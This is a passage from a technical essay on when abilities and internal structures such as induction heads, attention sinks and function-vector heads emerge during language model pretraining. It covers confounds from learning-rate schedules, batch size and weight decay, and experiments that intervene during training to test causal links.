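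A full test therefore needs four branches from the same checkpoint, with the old and new data each trained at both a constant and a falling learning rate. The OLMo 2 comparison has no branch with new data at a constant learning rate, so it can't show whether the maths mixture would have worked as well without the decay.

### Why a mid-schedule checkpoint is not a shorter run

A checkpoint taken 100 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run has been trained on as much text as a model whose training was planned to end at 100 billion, but only the second model has finished its learning rate decay. If the checkpoint fails a test, we can conclude that those particular weights can't do the task, but not that 100 billion tokens are too few to learn it.

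The OLMo 2 multiple-choice scores show how this affects a claim that an ability was "not yet there". With a threshold of 72, a researcher would have judged the ability absent at 4 trillion tokens. But decay on the old mixture, with only 1.25% more data, raised the score to 74. The maths score stayed low after the same test, which supports the claim that the maths ability was not yet there.

Unfinished schedules can also distort comparisons between runs. Walsh and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with four peak learning rates. Higher rates gave lower loss at first, but lower rates eventually overtook them, and for the two lowest rates the crossover came well after 200 billion tokens. When they took each version's checkpoint at 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over another 50 billion, all four finished with nearly the same training loss. If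 an ability were dated by when the loss passed a threshold, these runs would have different onsets, even though they produced about equally good models.

### Batch size and weight decay in Olsson and colleagues' runs

A larger batch averages the gradient over more text, so the variance of the gradient noise falls in proportion to the batch size. In the formula above, doubling the batch therefore reduces the excess loss as much as halving the learning rate. It also doubles the number of tokens in each step, so a process that needs a fixed number of steps will look slower on a graph plotted against tokens.

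Olsson and colleagues increased the number of tokens per step in their two largest models, with 24 and 40 layers, at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the phase-change window. They ruled out other scheduled changes as causes of the phase change, but not this one. The increase can't be the general cause, because their four smaller full-scale models went through the phase change without it.

The change in batch size could have shifted the timing a little. Suppose the batch size doubled at step 2,048 in a model whose heads would otherwise have started forming at 2.5 billion tokens. If Aoyama and colleagues' batch-size formula applies to the training that remained before that point, the doubling would have delayed the start by about 0.2 billion tokens. Checkpoints spaced at least a factor of two apart can't show a delay that small.

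In OLMo models, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.1η at every step, where η is the learning rate, so the shrinkage weakens as the learning rate falls. Changing the weight decay can also change the speed of learning. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) note in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that weight decay interacts with normalization, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size. Normalization cancels much of the effect of a weight matrix's overall size, so a step of a given length changes the output more when weight decay has shrunk the weights.

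Weight decay can produce a trend even when it is held constant. Walsh and colleagues found that it gradually shrank the vectors representing each token, while the gradients grew. Someone tracking either quantity across checkpoints could mistake the trend for a stage of learning.

Olsson and colleagues abruptly reduced weight decay at step 4,750 when training their small models, and every model's loss curve bends slightly at exactly that step. The models differed in depth and in whether they had MLPs, and they included one-layer models that never went through the phase change, so the shared bend suggests an outside cause. The bend alone doesn't identify that cause, because models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, and an unusual batch of text could leave a similar mark. Here the training record identifies the weight decay reduction as the cause. The reduction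 came at about 5 billion tokens, well after the small models' phase change ended at about 3 billion, so it can't explain the phase change.

### Branches, constant rates and overlays

The most direct control is to decay the learning rate separately from each checkpoint being compared. The researcher restarts from the checkpoint's saved weights and optimizer state, lowers the learning rate to zero over a fixed number of tokens from the original data mixture, and then tests the resulting model. If the ability now appears at an earlier checkpoint, the original date partly reflected the schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, each run of 50 billion tokens would take about 1.25% of the compute used in the first stage of training.

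A second branch from the same checkpoint should continue at a constant learning rate, on the same data and for the same number of tokens as the first. This shows how much of the change comes from extra training. If an ability appears during a long stretch at a constant learning rate, decay can't explain its timing, although a change in batch size or data still could.

Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints approximates learning-rate decay with less compute, because it removes some of the noise without further training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints at a time, saved 500 steps apart during a run with a constant learning rate. The averaged models had lower loss than the individual checkpoints, but higher loss than models trained with decay. After 3-bit quantization, however, the averaged models did better than every decayed model. Averaging is therefore a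 poor substitute for decay when the measurement depends on how easily the model is damaged.

Every developmental graph should show the learning rate, tokens per step, weight decay and data mixture on the same time axis as the results. These values should come from the training log, because developers sometimes depart from the plan. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports cutting the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.0005 partway through training because progress was slowing. In the last 10% of the run, the learning rate fell to zero and the share of high-quality data rose to 30%. The paper's loss graph shows the learning rate as a dashed line, so readers can see both reductions, but it would need a second line to show the change in data.

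## Listing what else changed at the same time

If a structure and an ability appear at the same time and no planned change in training explains the timing, other parts of the network may still have changed in the same window. Any of them could be producing the ability, and someone who measured only that structure can't rule them out.

### The shared-cause objection

Olsson and colleagues' main worry about their own claim was that the phase change might be when layers learn to work together. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, and later layers read the sum, so a head can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. Induction heads depend on this, but so does any other mechanism that needs heads in more than one layer, and those other mechanisms could be improving the in-context learning score instead.

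The one-layer models don't help to decide between these explanations. They never form induction heads, so the induction-head account predicts no jump in the score, and they show none. The shared-cause account also predicts no jump, because a one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers for any other purpose either.

The size of the change is also ambiguous. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so most new skills barely affect it. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and improves the prediction of that token by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.0003 nats. The phase change makes a visible bump in the loss curve, so either induction heads help with a great deal of ordinary text or several things improved together. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final in-context learning appears in this window, and they call it naive to credit all of that to induction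 heads.

### Three causal graphs

At least three causal graphs fit the same pair of curves:

| Explanation | Causal graph | Curves in the window | Ability if the structure never forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure causes the ability | structure → ability | Both rise | Missing or weaker |
| A shared cause produces both | structure ← shared cause → ability | Both rise | Unchanged |
| The ability has another mechanism, which happened to form at the same time | other mechanism → ability (no arrow to or from the structure) | Both rise | Unchanged |

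The third column is the same in every row, so we can't tell which graph is right from the onsets, even if we date them perfectly. The last column differs between rows, but filling it in requires an experiment.

More than one graph can be correct at once. Induction heads could produce part of the improvement in the in-context learning score while other multi-layer mechanisms produce the rest. If all of these mechanisms form in the same window, timing doesn't show how much each contributes, so it can't distinguish between the weak and strong versions of Olsson and colleagues' claim.

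### What changes early in pretraining

Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head can specialise within the same window early in training, and changes outside the attention heads happen then too. One is a change in how well a model's predictions account for the time people spend on each word, which Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. Because people tend to slow down at unexpected words, Aoyama and Wilcox predicted reading times from a set of basic features, added the model's surprisal (the negative log probability it gave each word), and measured how much the prediction improved. This improvement grows up to a point in training and then shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

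The next table collects dates for Pythia models:

| Change | Model | When (billion tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on grammatical sentence pairs goes from chance to above 90% | Pythia-1B | 0.13 to 4 | *Crosscoding Through Time* |
| The output of the future top induction head spreads over many more directions | Pythia-1B | 0.13 to 0.54 | Xu |
| Word categories become recognisable in the readout | Pythia-160M | 0.27 to 2.1 | He and colleagues |
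| First strong induction head | Pythia-1B | By 2.1 | Xu |
| 30 previous-token heads | Pythia-1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | Xu |
| 30 heads that attend mostly to the current token | Pythia-1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | Xu |
| Attention sinks reach 10% of heads | Pythia-1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | Xu |
| Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure | Several sizes | About 2 | Aoyama and Wilcox |
| Fit to human reading times peaks | Several sizes | About 2 | Aoyama and Wilcox |
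| Accuracy on few-shot tasks starts to rise | Seven sizes | About 2 | Yin and Steinhardt |

All ten changes fall within the first 2.1% of Pythia's training, so a researcher could pair any of the structures with any of the abilities in an argument from timing.

The reading-time result shows how hard it can be to separate changes that happen together. Earlier work had put the peak at about 2 billion tokens, suggesting that the amount of text was what mattered. Aoyama and Wilcox trained their own GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which moved the onset of specialised heads, and the peak moved with it. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude in training tokens and on three of the four sets of reading data, which is strong evidence against a peak at a fixed number of tokens. But they dated the transition both by induction heads and by attention that follows grammar, and the peak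 followed both.

They then removed heads one at a time. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads that scored higher on induction tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times, as expected if those heads cause the decline. In small GPT-2 models, several of the correlations were reversed, and Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that they can't attribute the decline to specific heads. The decline also began at about the same time in their one-layer and two-layer models. Since a one-layer model can't form induction heads, those heads can't fully explain the decline.

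A list like this can only include what somebody thought to measure. Xu scored every head for six attention patterns, which is more thorough than looking for induction alone, but a head that does something else would not stand out. Barez and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need a list of patterns. For each head, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that head's weights, and tracks this sensitivity through training. In a two-layer model, heads of the same type followed similar curves, and the method revealed a previously undocumented group of heads that memorise common token sequences. The method takes a lot of compute, and researchers have so far used it only on toy models.

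### How many matches to expect by chance

The earlier calculation for eight unrelated structures gets worse with a longer list. With 20 structures and 12 equally likely intervals, the chance that at least one shares the ability's interval is

1 − (11/12)^20 ≈ 82%

To bring this below 5%, a researcher would need about 390 intervals. With only four plausible intervals, the chance is 99.7%.

The expected number of matches is often more useful than the chance of at least one. For 20 unrelated structures and 12 intervals, it is 20/12, or about 1.7. Suppose the real mechanism is also among the candidates and matches 90% of the time, as in the earlier examples. Timing then narrows 21 candidates to two or three, usually including the right one, but choosing between them takes other evidence. With four intervals, about five unrelated structures would match as well.

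These structures probably don't appear independently, since a change that helps one head specialise may help others too. If all 20 always appeared together, the chance of any match would fall to 8%, but a match would produce 20 false candidates at once, so the expected number would still be 1.7.

Screening individual heads makes the list much longer. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 attention heads. If each head specialised during one of 12 training intervals, picked at random, about 85 would do so in the interval when the ability appeared.

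### Induction heads and attention sinks

Candidates that appear together in one model may appear at different times in another. In Pythia-1B, the first few induction heads and the first few attention sinks appear between the same two checkpoints, so an observer could take them for parts of one event. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu reports that induction heads appear 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks, measured in training tokens, and concludes that the two are separate transitions.

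The size of the gap depends on an uneven comparison. Xu dates induction by the third induction head, but dates sinks by the point at which they make up half of all heads. OLMo 1B and OLMoE have 256 heads each, so half is 128. If we use the third head for both, the dates are:

| Model | Third induction head (billion tokens) | Third attention sink (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
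| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 | 52 to 117 |
| OLMoE | Before 20 | Before 20 |

In OLMo 1B the sinks still come later, by a factor of somewhere between 2 and 12. (One passage of the paper mentions a first sink at 10 billion tokens, but the tables show none up to 52 billion.) OLMoE already had about nine sinks at its first public checkpoint, so we can't tell which came first. The evidence for two separate onsets therefore comes from one model. The other result, that sinks keep spreading long after induction heads have formed, holds in all three models.

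Dating heads by a count can make an effect seem to come before its cause. An induction head needs a previous-token head to work, but Xu dates previous-token heads by the appearance of the thirtieth, which in OLMo 1B comes between 52 and 117 billion tokens, well after the induction heads. OLMo 1B must have had at least one previous-token head much earlier, and the other 29 or so came later.

Xu also describes OLMo 1B and OLMoE as trained on the same collection of web text, DCLM, and attributes the different ways their sinks spread to architecture. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a different dataset for OLMo 1B, Dolma. If the card is right, the comparison may mix a difference in data with a difference in architecture. An error in naming the dataset wouldn't affect the order of events within OLMo 1B.

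### Function-vector heads

Timing during training and experiments on finished models suggested that different kinds of head matter for few-shot tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in prompts with ten worked examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the right answer more likely.

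In Pythia models, induction heads appear and few-shot accuracy first rises at about step 1,000. Function-vector heads appear much later, at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Anyone looking for the heads that appeared when few-shot accuracy first rose would therefore choose the induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads from 12 trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, but the two kinds resemble each other. Few heads are in the top 2% on both scores, yet function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads in place, removing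 induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones.

This is strong evidence about the finished models, but it doesn't show what produced the first rise in accuracy. Function-vector heads came too late to have started it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads did, and that function-vector heads took over later. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. On this account, the timing evidence correctly linked induction heads to the start of the ability but was misleading about which heads the finished models rely on. Removing induction heads at a checkpoint soon after step 1,000 would directly test whether they produced the first rise.

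The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened Olsson and colleagues' score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the study doesn't refute their claim about that score, but it shows that knowing when one measure of in-context learning changes during training doesn't justify conclusions about the other.

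Heads that appear together and look alike can also develop differently later. At 6.3 billion tokens, two heads in Pythia-1B had nearly equal scores for induction, 172 and 164 on Xu's scale. The first kept its role, but the second lost most of its induction behaviour and became an attention sink, as did two others. No measurement of the heads' onset could have predicted which would last. Removing the three that became attention sinks cut accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 percentage points when done soon after they formed, but made no detectable difference when done in the final model.

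The same paper describes a relevant head in OLMoE that a search for induction heads would miss. The head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, instead of the token that followed that occurrence, and it did not score as an induction head at any checkpoint. Removing it from the final model lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.2 percentage points, a large share of the intact model's 4% to 5%. Removing random heads in the same layer lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points.

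### Smooth curves that hide many changes

A loss curve with only one bump doesn't rule out other changes, because averaging can hide them. Suppose a model learns 12 skills, one in each interval between checkpoints, and each skill lowers the average loss by the same amount. The loss then falls in a straight line, with no bumps.

The method that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to split the loss by direction is called POLCA. They chose directions in which the loss curves steeply. If the weights move a distance d along a direction in which an example's loss has slope g and curvature c, the contribution of that movement to the change in loss is approximately

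gd + ½cd²

Adding up these contributions over training gives each example one curve per direction. The researchers then grouped examples with similar curves.

In their small model for adding three-digit numbers, the ordinary loss levelled off at about step 1,000. They counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerated most after that point.

| How they split the loss | Groups with a hidden breakthrough | Highest share of "carry" examples in any group |
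|---|---|---|
| By example only | 0% | 51% |
| By example and individual weight | 1.9% | 79% |
| By example and direction (POLCA) | 35.5% | 97% |

Even a smooth curve has a point where it accelerates most, so the 35.5% is not a count of sudden events. Comparing the rows is more informative. Splitting the loss by individual weight also produces many curves but found almost no late breakthroughs, so POLCA's result doesn't come simply from having more curves to search.

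They also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Ordinary loss curves for individual tokens showed breakthroughs only very early in training. POLCA showed sudden changes at other times in groups of tokens with similar grammar, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method would be hard to apply to most released models because the researchers measured the addition model every 20 steps and had to compute the curvature of the loss repeatedly.

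An accuracy curve can hide changes in the same way. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a small transformer to work out from examples which of three tasks it faced. With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own attention pattern:

1. The model ignored the examples and reached 30% to 40%.
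2. It looked only at the answers in the examples, without matching them to the questions, and reached about 75%.
3. It combined each question with its answer and reached 100%.

With several heads per layer, different heads could specialise in different patterns at the same time, and accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. The larger models that people want to understand have many heads in every layer, so a smoothly rising score in those models is poor evidence that nothing else changed.

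### Sharp changes from gradual parts

Conversely, a score can jump even though no part of the network would have changed suddenly on its own. Barez and colleagues give induction heads as an example, citing *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). They summarize it as showing that many heads develop gradually and that their contributions add up to produce the sharp transition. The cited paper does find that the heads' contributions add up, but it explains the sharp transition differently.

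Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences of two labelled images followed by a third to label. The third image belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the model was guessing between the two labels, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

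Several heads in the second layer learned induction. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with all the others in that layer switched off, and the others together also reached about 98% without it. Removing any one of the others made almost no difference. So removing heads one at a time can wrongly suggest that a working induction head does nothing.

But gradual contributions can't add up to a sharp total. If each head's contribution rises from zero to its final level, the total's slope, relative to its final level, is a weighted average of the heads' slopes measured the same way, so it can't exceed the steepest of them. A pass/fail score could still turn a gradual total into a jump, but Singh and colleagues also found a sharp drop in the loss. They saw the sharp change even when only one second-layer head was active throughout training, so it doesn't require several heads.

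They attribute the sharp change to the network learning three parts at once, all of which must work together in an induction head: an earlier head that copies information about the previous token, a step that matches the current token to an earlier one, and a step that copies the answer to the output. When they held the other parts fixed during training, the network learned each part smoothly.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let a, b and c stand for how well the three parts work, with 1 as the target for each, and let the ability be their product, abc. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent improves a at the rate

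bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are both close to zero, improving a hardly lowers the loss, so a hardly changes. The same is true of the other two. If all three have the same value x, each grows at the rate x²(1 − x³):

| Value of each part (x) | Ability (x³) | Growth rate of each part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 0.22 |

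Each part speeds up by a factor of about 22 as it goes from 0.1 to 0.5. When the parts are half formed, the ability is only at 12.5%.

Parts that depend on one another start to develop faster at the same time, so several candidates may be real components of one mechanism, and choosing only one would be a mistake. Parts can also develop substantially before the ability is visible, so a search limited to components that jumped in the same window as the score could miss some that the ability needs.

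### What recurrence across models rules out

Olsson and colleagues reply that the coincidence recurs in many models. This rules out pure chance but not a shared cause, as the Bayes' rule example showed. If unrelated onsets share an interval one time in 12, they would do so in three models out of three only once in 1,728 tries. Even under the loosest standard used earlier, by which unrelated onsets match 62.5% of the time, they would match in ten models out of ten less than 1% of the time.

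These figures assume that the models are independent, but models trained the same way on the same text could share the same coincidence. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by training some of their small models on a different dataset, where they saw the same phase change. I think that is enough to set aside the graph in which another mechanism happened to form at the same time, but not the graph with a shared cause.

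Differences between models are more useful than their number. If a companion arrives at another time in some model and the ability doesn't move with it, the companion is not the explanation. For some candidates on the list, this kind of evidence already exists:

- Previous-token heads can form in one-layer models, since they only need to attend one position back. These models never show the jump in the in-context learning score, so previous-token heads are not enough by themselves.
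- Function-vector heads arrive too late in Pythia to explain the first rise in few-shot accuracy.
- Attention sinks come after induction heads in OLMo 1B. But Xu didn't measure the in-context learning score, so we don't know which of the two the score would have followed.
- Attention that follows grammar appeared at about the same time as induction heads across Aoyama and Wilcox's models, so their results don't separate the two.

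The shared cause that Olsson and colleagues proposed, layers starting to work together, is the hardest to separate from induction heads. In an ordinary transformer, the heads can't form until this happens, so no such model will have the heads without the proposed cause. The informative case would be a model whose layers work together but which has no induction heads. Ordinary training may never produce one, so a researcher would probably have to create it by intervening.

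## Intervening during training to test the link

In most causal experiments on language models, researchers remove a part from the finished model. This takes much less compute than intervening during training, but it tests the part's role in the finished model rather than its role during training.

### What removing a part can show

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from their small models in more than 50,000 tests. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning, as measured by their score, came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In-context learning in these models is essentially a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head shows fairly directly what it adds. In models with MLPs, each part's contribution is harder to isolate, because heads and MLPs can produce the improvement together and removing either would spoil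 it.

In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M harmed in-context copying more than removing any of 24 randomly chosen heads. But removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In GPT-2 models, removing the induction head had a weak effect or none that the test could detect.

Even a clean removal compares the wrong pair of models for a claim about development. Let A stand for how well a model performs:

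effect of removal = A(trained with the structure) − A(trained with it, then removed)

effect of formation = A(trained with the structure) − A(trained without it)

The structures a network needs to learn an ability can differ from those it needs after training, because the rest of the network adapts to a structure during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes how a vestigial part could become so entangled with other circuits that the network fails without it, even if the ability never depended on it. A network may also need a structure to learn something and later manage without it.

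| | Ability appears in a run without the structure | Ability does not appear in a run without the structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal from the finished model destroys the ability** | The model came to rely on the structure, but training had another route | The model needed the structure to learn the ability and still uses it |
| **Removal changes little** | No sign that the ability depends on the structure | The model needed the structure only while learning, or now has backups |

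Only intervening on training can identify the column, because removal experiments identify just the row. Removing the heads from a checkpoint, even one saved soon after they formed, can't show what training would have produced without them.

### Making induction heads easier to form

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, with a list from each earlier position, called the key. In a one-layer model, each key describes only the token at its own position. An induction head needs keys that also describe the token before it, so it normally depends on a head in an earlier layer.

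Olsson and colleagues built that information into the architecture with "smeared keys". The new key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary ones:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head has its own α, which it learns during training, and the function σ converts α to a number between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, "the Dursleys" is split into "Durs" and "leys". Suppose the query at the second "Durs" scores 10 against the ordinary key for "Durs" and 0 against all others. An ordinary head in a one-layer model would attend to the first "Durs", which doesn't help it predict "leys". If σ(α) is 0.1, the smeared key at the first "leys" scores 9 and the one at the first "Durs" scores 1. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so the first "leys" gets e^8, or about 3,000, times as much attention as the first "Durs". The head now attends where an induction head should, using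 only one layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed the large gain in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never show. In models with two or more layers, both the induction heads and the gain appeared earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major contributors to the gain, part of it might shift while the rest stayed at its usual point in training. They report that the gain shifted with the heads. They rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where smearing the keys made less difference.

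This is strong evidence against the shared cause that worried them most, that layers start working together. A one-layer model has no other layer to work with, so that can't explain its gain. But smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, which has other uses. A head could learn to tell "York" in "New York" from "York" alone. So some other mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens may produce part of the gain.

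Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the timing through the training data instead. They estimated how properties of the model's parts respond to small changes in the data, and collected the responses in a matrix χ. To produce a desired change dμ in the model, the smallest suitable change in the data is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. In a language model with 3 million parameters, one pattern in χ linked tokens in repeated text to the induction circuit. Giving those tokens more weight in training sped up the circuit's formation, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

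Wang and Murfet aimed to control the circuit, but their method could also test causation, because it can make the heads form earlier or later, and by different amounts. If one weighting makes the heads form slightly early and another makes them form very late, the timing of an ability that depends on them should shift to match in both cases. The test's weakness is that extra weight on repeated text would also train any other mechanism that uses repetition.

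### Penalising the structure

The researchers behind *Sudden Drops in the Loss* suppressed a structure by adding a penalty to the training loss. They studied BERT, a 12-layer masked language model in which some heads learn to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, took off slightly later. The new loss was

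ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In BLiMP, the model chooses the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE is a set of general language tasks.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
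| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

The researchers conclude that this attention structure is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. Their results support a weaker claim, because ordinary models beat guessing by 24 points and models trained with the structure suppressed still beat it by 17. Encouraging the structure also did not raise the BLiMP score.

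Suppression also raised the loss, so the lower BLiMP score could reflect a worse model overall. The third row is evidence against this, because those models had an even higher loss but matched the ordinary ones on BLiMP. A more serious problem is that the penalty discourages a word from attending to the words that determine its grammar. Any mechanism has to get information from the subject to choose between "is" and "are". The penalty may therefore have harmed grammar directly, whether or not the model normally uses the specialised heads for it.

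Aoyama and Wilcox applied two penalties to two-layer GPT-2 models trained on 10 billion tokens. One penalised grammatical attention, as in the BERT experiment. For the other, they fed the model repeating random sequences alongside its normal text and penalised attention to the token an induction head would attend to.

The copying penalty kept the best head's induction score near zero throughout training, and the in-context learning score ended up lower than in ordinary training, as we would expect if the heads produce the score. But at about 64 million tokens, when the heads form in an unpenalised run, the penalised models briefly predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying had begun to emerge and triggered the penalty. Without induction heads, a model would gain little from context, but context wouldn't make its predictions worse, so the penalty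 must have disturbed something else as well.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly wanted to know why a model's fit to human reading times gets worse after specialised heads form. The grammatical penalty generally improved the models' final fit. The copying penalty had mixed results, and on one of the four sets of reading data it made the fit worse at both strengths tested. The decline after the usual transition became smaller in many cases but often didn't disappear, and they acknowledge that they may not have suppressed the transition completely. The experiment makes it more likely that the transition contributes to the decline, but doesn't show which part of the transition is responsible.

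### Clamping activations and restricting weights

A penalty only discourages a structure, but in small models researchers can control the parts directly. Singh and colleagues wrote software that clamps chosen activations (the values a network computes from an input) to set values at every training step while the rest of the network learns. They used it on the two-layer transformer that learns to copy the label of a matching image.

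Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads from the start of training, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task on its own to near-perfect accuracy, though later than the full network did. A head's role also depends on the other heads, since the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when it trained alone.

This shows that learning the task doesn't require a particular head, or several heads at once, because any one of the eight is enough. It doesn't show which heads would matter in a language model. Switching off seven heads also reduces the network's capacity, which may slow learning for reasons unrelated to induction. Clamping a part at its ideal value lets the remaining parts learn from better input than they would normally receive, so the experiment shows what they can learn but not what held them back in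 the original run.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further and allowed only the proposed mechanism to learn. Their simplified two-layer transformer reads a list of items, each followed by a label, then sees one item again and has to give its label. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vector for each item, or about 115,000 weights if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that:

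- all weights start at zero
- each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data
- rotating the vectors for the items, labels or positions leaves the distribution of the data unchanged

When the researchers trained the model by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the weights took the predicted form, and three of the 19 numbers stood out, which together form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and one sends that label to the output. The researchers then fixed the other 16 at zero and trained only these three. The head still emerged and the loss still fell, slightly sooner than before.

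So induction heads can solve this task without help from the rest of the network. Smearing keys or adding penalties can't show this, because both leave the rest of the network free to contribute. But the task was designed to be solvable by matching and copying, whereas ordinary text offers many other ways to use context.

Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the list's length roughly quadruples the time. This conflicts with Aoyama and colleagues' formula for language models trained on text, in which doubling the sequence length cuts the number of steps by about 35%. The difference is probably because a longer list only adds wrong answers, while a longer text contains more repetition to learn from.

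### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, Hapax, leaves some tokens out of the training loss. If two neighbouring tokens have appeared together earlier in the text, an induction head could predict the second from the first, so Hapax excludes the second from the loss. The excluded tokens remain in the model's input. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, using Pythia's settings, and an ordinary model from the same seed. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

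In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. The Hapax model was worse at copying but mostly kept the ability to work out a task from examples. The table compares accuracy at the end of training, except for the first row, which is from step 5,000. The few-shot prompts contain five examples.

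| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Picking the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Finding a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The 34 tasks include naming a country's capital and translating a word. Some have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score by copying it. Excluding the right answer from the examples creates the opposite bias, because a model that copies is then always wrong. On a sentiment task, excluding it lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 65% to 3% and raised the Hapax model's from 17% to 37%.

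The fairest comparison uses tasks where the answer would hardly ever appear in the examples anyway. The Hapax model formed 78% of past tenses and 77% of plurals correctly, against 55% and 64% for the ordinary model. Both models translated poorly, at 6% and 4%. When the answer was kept out of the examples, the two models began to improve on the 34 tasks at about the same point in training.

A control run makes it unlikely that the model lost copying because it had fewer tokens to learn from. Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, and after 5,000 steps the resulting model continued repeated sequences almost as well as the ordinary one (93.5%).

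The effect on the in-context learning score was very different from that on few-shot tasks. The score jumped as usual in the ordinary model, but got worse over training in the Hapax model. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts the ordinary model showed no jump either, and the two models scored about the same. The sudden gain that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to be mainly a gain in copying.

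This result strengthens their claim about the score but weakens the broader claim many readers took from it, that in-context learning in general begins at the phase change. It is also further evidence against the shared cause, which the results with smeared keys had already made less likely. The Hapax model still formed function-vector heads, and its later layers still used information about previous tokens, so its layers were working together, but its score didn't jump. In one-layer models with smeared keys, by contrast, the score improved without a second layer.

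The Hapax results have some important limits:

- **The rule also trains the model not to copy.** Whenever the current token has appeared before, the token that followed it then is always the wrong answer at the positions that still count. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest induction scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some of the fall in the in-context learning score may come from this active avoidance.
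- **Copying did not disappear.** By the end of training, the Hapax model continued repeated sequences about a third as well as the ordinary one.
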